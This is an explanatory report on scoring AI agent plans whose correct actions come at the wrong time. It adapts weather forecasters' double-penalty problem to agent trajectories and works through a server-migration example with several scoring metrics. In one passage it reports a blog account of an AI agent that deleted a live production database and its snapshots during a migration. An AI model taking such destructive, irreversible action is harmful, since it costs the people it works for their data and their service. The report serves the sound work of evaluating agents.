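# Scoring long agent plans whose correct actions come at the wrong time

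## What it means for a plan to be nearly right but mistimed

An AI agent is a computer program that carries out a task by choosing one action after another, such as searching a mailbox, editing a file, then ordering a cab. Evaluators often list the actions they expect and compare that list with what the agent did. The comparison is easy when the two lists match or when an action is missing. It is harder when the agent has done everything on the list, but some of it early, late or in a different order. Often this makes no difference to the result, but sometimes the timing alone causes harm, and a useful score has to distinguish the two cases.

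Weather forecasters face a similar problem when they predict a storm correctly but put it in the wrong place. A score that checks the map point by point counts that storm as two errors, which forecasters call the double penalty, and they have devised other scores that count it as a near miss. The online guide *Forecast verification* offers its methods for use in other fields too. The literature search for this report found no published work that applies weather verification to agent plans under that name. This report adapts the forecasters' scores to agent plans by combining them with tests that AI researchers already run on agents. The worked examples about a server move are original to this report.

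### Agents, actions and trajectories

"Agent" has no agreed definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the disagreement back to the 1970s and note that even leading AI companies stress different things. OpenAI writes of "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasizes language models that direct their own process and tool use. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, defines an agent as a system that perceives, keeps track of its situation, decides, acts and adapts to the results. This loop is the part that matters for scoring. It excludes a fixed script, which would run the same steps even if the backup disk were full, whereas an agent would respond with a step nobody had written in advance.

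*Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) gives the loop a compact notation. Let $x$ be the task. After $t$ steps the agent has behind it

$$\tau_t = ((a_1, o_1), \dots, (a_t, o_t)),$$

where $a_i$ is the action at step $i$ and $o_i$ is the observation that came back, such as a search result or an error message. The agent draws its next action from a policy $\pi$, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in view of the task and of everything so far:

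$$a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, \tau_t).$$

An agent bases each action on everything that has happened so far in the run, so a small early difference can change the rest of it. Two runs of the same agent on the same task may differ, and there is little reason to expect either to match a prepared list of actions step by step.

Definitions of *trajectory* differ in how much of this record they include. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the word for the whole record, including the model's reasoning and the tool outputs. Only the actions are needed to study timing, so *trajectory* here means the sequence of actions that the agent took, $a_1, \dots, a_T$. Anthropic distinguishes the trajectory from the *outcome*, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. If an agent finishes by writing that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists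 in the airline's database. A badly timed plan can have a perfect outcome, as in one of the cases below.

An action here is a call to a tool. It has a name (send an email) and arguments (the recipient and the text), and an agent can get the name right but the arguments wrong. Some actions only look something up, while others change the world. *GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a Meta benchmark that tests agents on a simulated smartphone, builds this distinction into every tool. Searching the mailbox is a *read action*, and sending a message is a *write action*.

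The *reference plan* is the sequence of actions, with or without clock times, that evaluators compare the trajectory against. Test designers differ in what they include in it. In Gaia2, it is the smallest set of write actions that solves the task, along with the dependencies between them. It leaves out read actions because many ways of gathering information lead to the same result. Tests of agents that operate a screen by clicking and typing often list every step of one demonstration instead.

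### Why a long task has many right trajectories

A plan can differ from the reference plan and still be correct, partly because the order of actions often doesn't matter. *ALRM* (Gaboardi dos Santos, Khadraoui and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that control a robot arm. In one scene, a spoon, a spatula and a can of coke sit next to a basket. If the instruction is to put everything into the basket, all six possible orders are correct, but a single reference plan contains only one. Eight actions with no constraints between them allow 40,320 orders. Real tasks allow far fewer because some actions depend on others (you can't test a server before you have put anything on it), but even a little freedom in the order is enough to make a single list a poor description of success.

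Exploration adds more differences from the reference. An agent that has never seen a user's calendar has to open it, and may open the wrong month first. Tang, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents* that the strictest form of comparison passes a run only if every step equals the step in the reference, so one exploratory click that the annotators did not foresee fails the task. Annotators cannot list every valid path in advance, and datasets usually supply only one. Human judges pass more of the same runs than the automatic comparison does.

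An agent may also take a route that the test's designers never thought of. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy during a flight-booking test. This gave the customer a better solution, but the model failed the test as written. Adjusting the score for early or late steps wouldn't fix this, because the actions themselves differed from the reference plan. The case shows that a single reference plan can leave out good solutions.

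The people who build such tests already know this, but *DynSTEER* (2026) finds that evaluators still mostly rely on a single reference path. A common workaround is to have a language model make the comparison and tell it to be lenient. The instructions to the judge in *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) describe the reference as one solution, "not as the only valid solution". They also require a true-or-false verdict on whether the order of the tools was reasonable. The template has no separate place for stating which orders are acceptable, so the judge has to infer them from the request and the two trajectories.

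### A shift, a displaced action and a late action

"Mistimed" covers several different things, and a score that handles one of them well may handle another badly.

A *shift* happens when the agent takes an extra step and every later action moves one place later. If the reference plan is $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and the agent starts with one additional lookup, then action $a_i$ appears at place $i+1$ for every $i$, but the actions stay in the same order. An omitted step also produces a shift, in the other direction. This complicates scoring because only the omission is a real error, not the resulting shift.

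A *displaced action* is a correct action that occurs earlier or later than in the reference plan. Displacing an action changes the order of the plan and shifts the neighboring actions. If one action goes from place 1 to place 4, the actions at 2, 3 and 4 each move one place earlier. A person reading the two lists can see that one action moved and the other three shifted as a result, but a program that only compares places counts four differences. When two adjacent actions trade places, even a person can't tell which one was displaced, because it is equally true that the first came late and that the second came early.

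An action can also be *late by the clock* even when it comes in the right order. One of the Gaia2 tasks asks the agent to message the colleagues the user will meet today, find out who is supposed to order the cab, and order one itself if nobody has answered after three minutes. An agent that orders the cab after seven minutes has taken the right actions in the right order, but the user may still miss the meeting. When Froger and colleagues let the simulated clock run while the models were thinking, GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, solved none of the time-sensitive tasks at its high reasoning setting. It solved 34.4 percent of them when thinking time did not count.

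An agent's delay in steps can differ greatly from its delay in clock time. It may take five extra steps in two seconds, or take no extra steps but spend an hour on a single step. A reference plan without clock times can't be used to detect the lost hour.

### The server move

Suppose a company runs a service on which customers can look up information but cannot change anything. It wants to move this service to a new server and gives the job to an agent. The reference plan has eight steps:

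1. Notify the users of the coming move.
2. Back up the database.
3. Verify the backup.
4. Load the backup onto the new server.
5. Test the new server.
6. Switch traffic from the old server to the new one.
7. Delete the old database.
8. Send a report to the company.

The notice must go out before the switch, but how long before doesn't matter. The other seven steps must happen in a fixed order, from the backup to the report.

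Some steps in the plan have to follow others, since nobody can verify a backup that does not exist yet. Other steps can run out of order, but it would be unwise. For example, an agent can delete the old database at step 4, and the command will work just as well then as later.

The service is read-only because anything customers entered after the backup would otherwise be missing from the new server, and every change of order would also raise the question of lost data. GitLab's *Migrate to a new server*, the official instructions for moving the company's code-hosting software, has administrators block new jobs and wait for queued ones to finish before making the backup. The rest of the procedure is close to the one above. Administrators warn users with a banner, make the backup, transfer and restore it, run checks and tests, and only then redirect traffic. They don't delete the old server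 but leave it in place with its services disabled.

The example includes the deletion because that step can do damage if it comes at the wrong time. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the blogger alexeyondata recounts how an AI agent, while cleaning up during a website migration, destroyed a course platform's live database and its automatic snapshots. The hosting company took about 24 hours to restore the data. In the server move, a verified backup always exists before the agent deletes anything, so readers can consider timing separately from permanent loss.

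These rules allow exactly five orders of the eight steps, because the notice can go in any position from 1 to 5 and the order of the other seven steps is fixed. Adding one harmless lookup raises the number of acceptable orders to 45, because the lookup can go in any of nine places in each of the five orders.

Here are the reference plan and five things that the agent might do instead:

| | Actions in order |
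|---|---|
| Reference plan | notify, back up, verify, load, test, switch, delete, report |
| Variant 1, extra lookup | **look at calendar**, notify, back up, verify, load, test, switch, delete, report |
| Variant 2, later notice | back up, verify, load, **notify**, test, switch, delete, report |
| Variant 3, early deletion | notify, back up, verify, **delete**, load, test, switch, report |
| Variant 4, no notice | back up, verify, load, test, switch, delete, report |
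| Variant 5, wrong recipients | **notify the wrong people**, back up, verify, load, test, switch, delete, report |

In variant 1, the agent looks at a calendar before it begins, perhaps to check for a holiday. The lookup changes nothing, and all eight steps follow in the correct order.

In variant 2, the notice goes out at step 4 instead of step 1. Users still hear about the move before the switch at step 6, which is all the task requires. If the company had promised its customers a full day's warning, step 4 might well be too late, but the reference plan contains no such promise and no clock times.

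In variant 3, the deletion moves from step 7 to step 4. Customers are still using the old server at that point, so deleting its database takes the service down. The service stays down while the agent loads and tests the new server, and comes back only with the switch at step 7. The plan still ends in the correct state, with the new server running, the old database deleted, and the report submitted. The outage is temporary, but it still counts as a *side effect*, a change to the world that the task did not ask for.

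In both Variant 2 and Variant 3, one correct action moves three places and the other actions keep their relative order.

Variants 4 and 5 are included for contrast, since neither contains a mistimed action that matters. In variant 4, the agent never sends the notice, so the customers discover the move when it happens. In variant 5, the agent sends the right text at the right time, but to people unconnected with the service. The customers again get no notice, and some strangers receive a puzzling message that the agent cannot take back.

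Before reading on, it may help to rank the five from best to worst, as if you had to answer for this agent to the company. The top of the list should be easy to rank. Further down, you will have to decide whether an outage that is over by the end is worse than a warning that never came, and whether a notice sent to the wrong people is better or worse than no notice.

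## Why forecasters say a misplaced storm is punished twice

The late notice in variant 2 resembles a storm that forecasters predict correctly but place in the next valley. When forecasts are scored point by point, a forecaster can get a better score by leaving such a storm out or by spreading it over half the map.

### One storm on nine squares

Goeber and Wilson, in *Why, when a model resolution is improved, do the forecasts often verify worse?*, explain the problem on a map of nine squares. (Both worked at the Met Office, Britain's weather service.) Suppose that rain falls only in the middle square, and that the forecast has exactly the right amount of rain one square to the east:

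| | West | Middle | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | dry | dry | dry |
| Center | dry | **observed storm** | **forecast storm** |
| South | dry | dry | dry |

Evaluators classify each square separately. A square is a hit if rain was forecast and fell, a miss if rain fell but was not forecast, a false alarm if rain was forecast but did not fall, and a correct rejection if rain was neither forecast nor observed. Here the middle square is a miss and the square to the east is a false alarm.

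Forecasters call this the double penalty because evaluators count one misplaced storm as two errors, a miss where the storm occurred and a false alarm where the forecast put it. Forecasting no storm would have counted as only one error.

The next table compares the misplaced storm with some alternatives, including a blurred forecast that spreads the same total rain over four squares. The blurred forecast's result depends on how much rain must fall before evaluators count it as rain.

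| Forecast | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Equitable threat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm in the right square | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Storm one square off | 0 | 1 | 1 | 7 | −0.06 |
| No storm | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Blurred, counting rain from 1 mm | 1 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0.16 |
| Blurred, counting rain from 4 mm | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The equitable threat score in the last column is a common summary of the counts. With $H$ hits, $M$ misses, $F$ false alarms and $N$ squares, it is

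$$\text{ETS} = \frac{H - r}{H + M + F - r}, \qquad r = \frac{(H+M)(H+F)}{N},$$

where $r$ is the number of hits to expect from luck alone. The storm one square off gets the lowest score in the table.

The same thing happens when evaluators measure amounts of rain. Lledó, Haiden and colleagues, in *Scale-dependent verification of precipitation and cloudiness at ECMWF* (the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts), note that a misplaced feature has twice the error of a flat forecast without it. They apply this to time as well as space, since a shower forecast for the wrong hour is a miss at one hour and a false alarm at another.

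Point-by-point scores also ignore how far the forecast storm was from the real one. On the nine squares, a storm forecast in the far corner gets the same −0.06 as one forecast in an adjacent square. Lledó, Skok and Haiden (2024), in *Quantifying double-penalty effects and mitigating their impact on forecast verification*, treat this as a separate problem, because a forecaster who halves the typical location error may see no improvement in the score.

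Storms are wider than one grid square, so a slightly misplaced forecast still overlaps the storm. Goeber and Wilson work out how much overlap a sharp forecast needs. Suppose a rain area of strength 1 lies next to a dry area of the same size, and let $f$ be the fraction of the rain area that the forecast covers. The root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) is then $\sqrt{1-f}$. Predicting rain of strength ½ over both areas always gives an error of ½, so the sharp forecast has a lower error only if $f$ is above ¾. An action in a plan fills a single place in the list, so moving it by even one place leaves no overlap.

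### Finer models with worse scores

A weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid. With grid squares 100 km wide, it produces broad areas of rain, which usually overlap with the real rain somewhere. With squares 5 km wide, it can produce individual storms, each of which can be in the wrong place. Finer grids therefore made forecast maps more realistic but also led to more double penalties.

An early alternative to point-by-point scoring came from Hoffman and colleagues (1995), in *Distortion Representation of Forecast Errors*. They asked how much of a forecast's error would disappear if one could slide the forecast map until it fitted the true one. Let $F$ be the forecast and $T$ the truth. First they move the forecast to the best fit, which gives $F_d$. Then they adjust its strength, which gives $F_a$. The total error splits into three parts:

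$$F - T = (F - F_d) + (F_d - F_a) + (F_a - T).$$

Hoffman and colleagues split forecast error into displacement error, amplitude error and a residual that remains after correcting for both. They allowed only broad, smooth movements of the forecast. Without a limit like this, one could rearrange almost any forecast to match almost any actual weather and call the whole error displacement.

In *Distortion Representation of Forecast Errors for Model Skill Assessment and Objective Analysis*, a 1998 report to NASA, Hoffman sought measures of forecast skill closer to people's subjective judgment. Moving the forecast features and adjusting their strength removed 74 percent of the squared error in sea-level pressure at 12 hours and 95 percent at five days, compared with 41 and 76 percent for a quantity with more fine detail. Because these figures include the strength corrections, they overstate the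 effect of displacement. In a forecast of the March 1993 storm on the American East Coast, for example, the storm's center was both too far to the west-northwest and much too weak. *Unraveling positional and structural errors in numerical weather forecast models* (2021) separates the two kinds of error and still attributes more than half of the error variance to misplaced features and only about a quarter to errors of structure.

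A group at the University of Washington made the puzzle about finer grids well known. *Does Increasing Horizontal Resolution Produce Better Forecasts?* (Mass, Ovens and colleagues, 2001) compared two years of forecasts for the Pacific Northwest on grids of 36, 12 and 4 km. Rain forecasts scored better at 12 km than at 36 km but generally worse at 4 km than at 12 km, even though earlier studies had found that finer grids made the weather look more realistic. The group's journal article followed in 2002, and *Spatial Forecast Verification* (Gilleland, Ahijevych and colleagues, 2012) reproduces an example from it in which the weather arrives at the wrong time. The root-mean-square error in that example rises as the grid gets finer, from 4.19 millibars at 36 km to 4.81 at 12 km and 5.25 at 4 km. *Novel measures for summarizing high-resolution forecast performance* (Gilleland, 2021) cites the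 2002 article for the double penalty.

The double penalty probably doesn't explain the whole decline. Mass and colleagues also found that the 4 km model produced too much rain on windward slopes, a real fault that deserves a lower score. Gilleland (2024) adds that a finer grid has many more points where errors can occur, so small errors add up. But near misses were common too. Weygandt (2004) reports that detailed rain forecasts often got worse threat scores than smooth ones, even though they depicted the overall character of the rain quite accurately.

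In workshop slides from *Spatial and Object-Oriented Verification* (2004), Brown and Elizabeth Ebert, of the Australian weather bureau's research center, show a 5 km and a 100 km rain forecast for Sydney and ask which one people would rather use. They also describe early methods that check a whole region around a point for the event. Gilleland and colleagues cite Ebert's 2008 paper for this approach, later called neighborhood verification.

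### Why it pays to blur

Brown and Ebert's slides also contain what has become a standard teaching example of the problem. A storm drops 10 mm of rain. One forecast puts 10 mm in the wrong place, and the other spreads the same total over a larger area that includes the right place. The root-mean-square error is about 4.7 for the first forecast and 2.7 for the second.

Their figures fit a map of nine squares with the blurred rain in three of them. The sharp forecast is then wrong by 10 mm in two squares:

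$$\sqrt{\frac{10^2 + 10^2}{9}} \approx 4.7.$$

The blurred forecast has about 3.3 mm in each of three squares. It is 6.7 mm short in one square and 3.3 mm over in two:

$$\sqrt{\frac{6.7^2 + 3.3^2 + 3.3^2}{9}} \approx 2.7.$$

A forecast of no rain would get 3.3, so it also beats the sharp forecast. Squaring penalizes one large error more than several small ones, and a forecaster who spreads the rain out replaces large errors with small ones.

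Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, show that this holds for any uncertain forecast. Let $Y$ be the true value of some quantity, scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let $X$ be the forecast, also with mean 0, with standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$ with the truth. The number $\rho$ describes how much the forecaster knows, and $\sigma$ how boldly the forecast varies. Multiplying out the square gives the expected error:

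$$E(X-Y)^2 = E(X^2) + E(Y^2) - 2E(XY) = \sigma^2 + 1 - 2\sigma\rho.$$

The same expression can take another form:

$$\sigma^2 + 1 - 2\sigma\rho = (\sigma - \rho)^2 + 1 - \rho^2.$$

The forecaster can't do anything about $1-\rho^2$ without learning more about the weather. But $\sigma$ is open to choice, and the error is smallest at $\sigma = \rho$. Unless the forecast is perfect, that means a forecast that varies less than the real weather does. Some values show how large the reward is:

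| Correlation $\rho$ | Error with realistic variation ($\sigma = 1$) | Error with the best blurring ($\sigma = \rho$) | Error of a flat forecast ($\sigma = 0$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.60 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1 |

Blurring hardly changes the score of a forecaster who knows a lot. At a correlation of 0.5, a realistic forecast scores the same as a flat one, and below that it scores worse. The bottom row shows the double penalty again, with two units of error for a realistic forecast that is entirely in the wrong place and one for no forecast.

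Goeber and Wilson derive the same optimum and call the practice hedging. By their rule, a forecaster whose forecasts have a correlation of 0.7 with the truth should cut the variation by 30 percent. Lledó and colleagues warn that a modeler who judges a model by root-mean-square error may be tempted to tune it this way.

CLEX's *New metrics for assessing small scale wind processes in Bureau forecasts* has an analogy with dice. (CLEX is an Australian climate research center.) Roll a red die as the weather and an identical blue die as the forecast. Then replace the blue die with a ball that has 3.6 written on it. The ball is never right, and it looks nothing like a die, but it wins. The average error is 1.5 for the ball and about 1.94 for the die. (CLEX printed lower figures, 1.32 and 1.6, with the same ranking.)

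If evaluators count only misses and false alarms, a forecaster can sometimes score better by naming no square. Suppose the forecaster is sure that exactly one storm will form, and the most likely square has probability $p$. Naming that square leads to two errors, a miss and a false alarm, if the storm forms elsewhere, so the expected number of errors is $2(1-p)$. Naming no square always leads to one error, so it is the better choice whenever $p$ is below one half. This version is closer to an agent's situation, because an agent can leave out an email but can't send a third of it at each of three steps.

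### Training a model not to blur

Training can cause blurring even when nobody is cheating. It adjusts a machine-learned weather model to lower a *loss function*, a score of the model's errors on past weather. If that score is mean squared error, training pushes the model toward $\sigma = \rho$. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, was trained this way. It forecasts hurricane tracks well but makes the storms too weak.

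Subich and colleagues, who work at Canada's environment ministry, changed the loss function. They treat a weather map as a sum of waves of different lengths. For each wavelength $k$, let $a_k$ be the strength of the waves in the forecast, $b_k$ their strength in the real weather, and $c_k$ how well the two line up, with 1 for a perfect match. Mean squared error is then

$$\text{MSE} = \sum_k \left[(a_k - b_k)^2 + 2a_k b_k(1 - c_k)\right].$$

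The first term measures waves of the wrong strength, and the second measures waves in the wrong place. But the second term also contains $a_k$. If the model can't tell where the small waves belong, it can lower this term by making them weaker. Subich and colleagues replaced the product $a_k b_k$ with the larger of the two squares:

$$\text{AMSE} = \sum_k \left[(a_k - b_k)^2 + 2\max(a_k^2, b_k^2)(1 - c_k)\right].$$

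Weakening the waves no longer reduces the second term, and it increases the first. In the one-variable example with $\rho = 0.5$, the blurred forecast's error rises from 0.75 to 1.25, while the realistic forecast's error stays at 1. The change only removes the advantage of blurring. A sharp storm in the wrong place still receives the same penalty as before, with no credit for being close.

They then fine-tuned GraphCast by continuing to train the finished model on weather from 2016 to 2021. They began with forecasts of a single six-hour step and extended them in stages to three days. This took about 26 days on one graphics processor, compared with roughly a year to train a similar model from scratch. They tested the result on weather from 2022.

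The effective resolution, meaning the smallest scale at which the forecasts still vary realistically, went from 1,250 km to 160 km. In a five-day forecast of Hurricane Ian, both versions placed the storm within about 125 km of its true position, but the original made it unrealistically weak. Across that summer's tropical cyclones, the two versions predicted position equally well, and the new one predicted strength clearly better. Extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement, because the fine detail stayed blurred when Subich and colleagues ran the same training schedule with ordinary mean squared error.

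The two resolution figures are not quite comparable. The 1,250 km is the wavelength at which the original's five-day forecasts have lost a quarter of the natural variation. The new model hardly loses any, so the researchers instead used the wavelength at which it starts to produce too much variation. Its short-range rain forecasts also got worse. Subich and colleagues explain that rain is local and never negative, which makes it a poor fit for a method based on waves. Actions in a plan resemble rain more than air pressure in this respect, so this loss function is unlikely to help with plans directly.

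### Four families of remedy

Most researchers who wanted fairer scores changed how forecasts were compared with observations, rather than the forecasts themselves. *Spatial forecast verification* (2010) and *Verifying forecasts spatially* both sort the new methods into four families.

- Neighborhood methods compare how much rain the two maps have in a window around each point, as the Fractions Skill Score does.
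- Scale-separation methods split both maps into coarse and fine patterns and score each scale separately, so that a forecast can do well on the broad rain area and badly on the individual showers.
- Object-based methods, such as MODE, pick out whole storms on both maps, pair them up and compare their position, size and strength.
- Field-deformation methods stretch and shift the forecast until it fits the truth, then report how much movement it took and what error is left.

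The first two families smooth or filter the maps before comparing them, while the last two measure displacement directly. Hoffman's method belongs to the fourth. Gilleland's 2021 article describes a difficulty with it, which is that someone has to decide how much movement is as bad as a given amount of leftover error, and the weather data don't determine this.

### A faulty score or a fair charge

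All these remedies assume that a near miss deserves some credit. Lledó and colleagues argue that it does, because people would prefer a forecast with the storm slightly out of place to one without a storm. They point out that forecasters who issue warnings look at the area around a point rather than taking each point's value literally. Goeber and Wilson add that a model that produces heavy rain in the wrong square today may get it right another time, while one that only ever produces drizzle will miss every heavy storm.

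Some users, however, need the exact place. Brown and Ebert list flash floods, winds in valleys, hurricane landfalls and space shuttle launches. Suppose a forecast puts a flood in the town east of a ridge, but the water comes down in the town to the west. The western town floods without warning, and the eastern town evacuates for nothing. These harms fall on different people, so counting them as two errors seems right. With no forecast, only the unwarned flood would have happened.

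Squared error is also defensible on narrower grounds. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (Pic, Dombry and colleagues, 2024) notes that it judges a forecast only by its mean. The blurred map is the correct answer if the question is how much rain to expect on average in each square. Using the same score to decide which model produces the most lifelike storms is a mistake.

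The argument from the two towns supports counting two errors, but it gives less support to blurring. A blurred forecast predicts light rain over both towns and a flood in neither. Goeber and Wilson conclude that the choice depends on the customer's costs. Someone who mainly fears getting wet without warning is better off with the blurred forecast. Someone who needs to know about heavy rain gets no warning of it from the blurred forecast, and may prefer the sharp one even though it puts the storm slightly in the wrong place.

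A practical test is whether the user would have lost less if the forecast had placed the storm closer to where it occurred. An emergency planner who sends crews to a whole county would have, so a score that ignores distance measures the wrong thing. For the launch pad, it may make no difference whether the lightning was forecast 20 or 200 km away, so the full penalty is fair. Both situations can occur within one plan, as with the late notice and the early deletion in the server move.

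## Which scores for agent plans punish a misplaced action twice

Applied to agent plans, the forecasters' complaint about point-by-point scores becomes an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. The score compares actions at fixed places in the list.
2. A displaced action therefore fails twice, at the place it left and at the place where it turned up.
3. Taking an action at the wrong time is a lesser fault than leaving it out.
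4. So the score ranks an agent that did everything, slightly out of order, below an agent that left something out.

The premise that late is better than never depends on the task. In the server move, a warning at step 4 is better than none, but deleting the old database at step 4 is worse than never deleting it. The deletion takes the service down, while keeping the database just leaves some clutter. The first two premises depend on the score, and evaluators of agents use several kinds.

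### Six scores on the server move

- *Position match* counts the places at which the trajectory and the reference plan have the same action.
- The *correct prefix* is the number of actions before the first difference.
- *Edit distance* is the least number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one list into the other.
- *In-order match* passes a run if every expected action occurs in the expected order, and allows extra actions in between.
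- *Any-order match* passes a run if every expected action occurs at all.
- *Kendall's tau* looks at every pair of actions that both lists contain. It is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the number of pairs.

The table gives these scores for the five variants. Higher is better except for edit distance, where lower is better. A notice sent to the wrong people counts as a different action from the notice in the reference plan.

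| | Position match (of 8) | Correct prefix (of 8) | Edit distance | In-order match | Any-order match | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variant 1, extra lookup | 0 | 0 | 1 | pass | pass | 1 |
| Variant 2, later notice | 4 | 0 | 2 | fail | pass | 22/28 |
| Variant 3, early deletion | 4 | 3 | 2 | fail | pass | 22/28 |
| Variant 4, no notice | 0 | 0 | 1 | fail | fail | 1 |
| Variant 5, wrong recipients | 7 | 0 | 1 | fail | fail | 1 |

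The extra lookup and the later notice do no harm, so a useful score should rank both above the rest, but no column does. People may disagree about how to rank the last three variants. The agent that wrote to strangers scores highest on position match. The later notice and the early deletion differ only on correct prefix, where the early deletion scores higher despite the outage.

### Position match and the gap that closes

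Position match is the score closest to the forecasters' grid. If an action moves from place $p$ to place $q$, and no action occurs twice, the number of places that no longer match is

$$|p - q| + 1.$$

When a score compares plans position by position, moving an action one place loses two matches, because the action it swaps with is also out of place. A forecast that puts a storm one grid square away is likewise wrong in two squares. Moving an action further loses more matches, because the actions in between shift as well. In a plan of eight actions, moving the first to the end leaves no matches.

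Leaving a storm out of a forecast doesn't move the other storms, but leaving an action out of a plan moves every later action up one place. A plan that omits the action at place $p$ of $n$ steps therefore loses $n - p + 1$ matches. This is why the plan without a notice gets 0 and the plan with a late notice gets 4. Position match ranks these two plans correctly, although it exaggerates both faults.

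Under position match, a late action never lowers the score more than a missing one, since it can't move further back than the end of the list. An early action lowers the score more than a missing one if it moves forward by more places than there are steps after it in the reference plan. The deletion moves forward three places and only the report comes after it, so deleting early scores 4, while never deleting scores 6. That ranking is also right, but only because an early deletion is so harmful. If the agent had sent the final report three places early instead, it would also have scored 4, while sending no report would have scored 7.

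The larger fault of position match is that one extra action shifts every action after it out of place. A single added calendar check loses the agent all eight matches, which is far worse than a double penalty. In *NextMe-800*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) give this as their reason for using edit distance to score predictions of what a person will do next. They argue that a single extra or missing action should not throw off the comparison for everything after it.

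*ComboBench* (2025) shows how little a strict position-by-position comparison can reveal. It tests whether models can produce the exact sequence of hand and head movements that carries out an action in a virtual reality game, such as taming a horse. A sequence passes only if it has the same number of steps as the reference and each step is close in meaning to the reference step at the same position. People given the same input as the models passed 1.2 percent of the time, while two models from 2024, Gemini-1.5-Pro and GPT-4o, passed 5.8 and 5.3 percent of the time.

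The models' figures are averages over runs with and without worked examples. Without examples, the two models passed 2.1 and 0.6 percent, and with five examples they passed 11.7 and 10.9 percent. The strict score seems partly to measure how well someone has learned the annotators' habits. People scored higher than every model on two looser scores, one that aligns common subsequences and one that ignores position. Order is probably only part of the explanation, since the strict score also fails a step whose wording is too far from the annotator's.

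### Scores that stop at the first error

The correct prefix does not count a displaced action twice, because it depends only on where the plan first goes wrong. A notice that comes one step late, seven steps late or never gets the same 0, since the plan is already wrong at the first step. An early action scores lower than a missing one. The plan that deletes the database early has a correct prefix of 3, while a plan that never deletes it has one of 6.

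*PADME* (Garg, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports both the correct prefix and exact match, which passes a run only if the whole list is identical. Its system turns written procedures into a graph of steps and then follows the graph. On business processes, it had the longest average prefix of the five methods compared, 5.15 actions, but the lowest exact-match rate, 0.30. ReAct, an older method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting, had an average prefix of 3.15 and an exact-match rate of 0.47. Garg and colleagues attribute their system's low exact-match rate to the flexible order of steps in these processes. If so, the two scores rank the agents in opposite ways partly because of differences in order that don't matter.

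They also report whether the last action was correct. All five variants of the server move end with the report, so all five would pass.

Scores with the same name can be calculated differently. *GeoAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents that analyze maps, uses "exact match" to mean a strict comparison of prefixes, while *Agent WARPP* (2025) uses it to mean that the entire sequence is identical.

### Edit distance charges exactly double

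Edit distance handles shifts well because an extra lookup or a missing notice adds only 1 to the distance, wherever in the plan it occurs. But it has no operation for moving an action, so correcting a misplaced one takes a deletion and an insertion, which add 2.

A short formula shows where the 2 comes from. Let the two lists have $n$ and $m$ actions, and let $L$ be the length of their longest common subsequence, the longest series of actions that occurs in both lists in the same order. With only insertions and deletions, the distance is

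$$n + m - 2L.$$

When the notice is late, the two lists share seven actions in the same order, so the distance is $8 + 8 - 14 = 2$. When it is missing, they still share seven, but one list has only seven actions, so the distance is $8 + 7 - 14 = 1$. Allowing substitutions doesn't change either result. A displaced action is unmatched in both lists, once as a miss and once as a false alarm, while an omitted action is unmatched in only one. Forecasters call this the double penalty. Edit distance doesn't compare fixed places, so the first premise of the argument is false for it, but the conclusion still holds for the notice.

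An action also receives the same penalty of 2 whether it is one place late or fifty. Dividing by the length of the longer list, as *CostBench* (2025) and *GRAFT* (2026) do, makes plans of different lengths comparable but keeps the two-to-one ratio. It also makes the penalty for a single error very small in long plans. In a plan of 100 actions, the penalty for the early deletion would be 0.02.

Some evaluators, including *GeoAgentBench* and *Agent WARPP* for tool calls, instead report the longest common subsequence as a share of the reference plan. Plans with the late notice, the early deletion, the missing notice or the wrong recipients then all score 7/8. This removes the double penalty, since a displaced action lowers the score by as much as an omitted one, but an agent still gets no credit for sending the notice late rather than never.

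Scores often penalize wrong arguments lightly. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses a weighted edit distance in which calling the right tool with the wrong arguments adds 0.5 and each insertion or deletion adds 1, so a move, which is a deletion plus an insertion, adds 2. Sending a notice to strangers is therefore penalized a quarter as much as sending it to the customers three steps late. *Agent WARPP* leaves arguments out of its precision and recall for tool calls and reports them separately. If evaluators compare only tool names, variant 5 is identical to the reference plan and gets a perfect mark on all six scores in the table.

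Halving the penalty for wrong arguments is defensible as partial credit, because the agent at least knew that it had to send a message. This is reasonable for a mistyped search query, which the agent can repeat, but less reasonable for a write action such as sending a message, which it can't take back.

### Counting pairs

Kendall's tau comes closest to what people want from a timing score, because the penalty grows with how far an action is from its correct place. Eight actions form 28 pairs. The late notice comes after three actions that should follow it, so 25 pairs are in the right order and 3 are reversed, which gives $(25-3)/28 = 22/28$. A notice only one place late would get 26/28.

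But tau covers only the actions that both lists contain. The plan without a notice has seven actions in the correct order and gets a 1. So tau scores omission higher than any displacement, even though it penalizes displacement only mildly. If evaluators instead keep all 28 pairs in the denominator and give no credit for pairs with a missing action, the plan without a notice gets 21/28, just below the plan with the late notice. In an $n$-step plan, moving an action $d$ places lowers the numerator by $2d$, and omitting it lowers the numerator by $n-1$. Including an action therefore scores better than omitting it only if the action is less than $(n-1)/2$ places from its correct position, which in the server move means at most three places. A plan with the notice four places late, just before the switch, would score lower than a plan with no notice, although the notice would still reach the customers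 in time.

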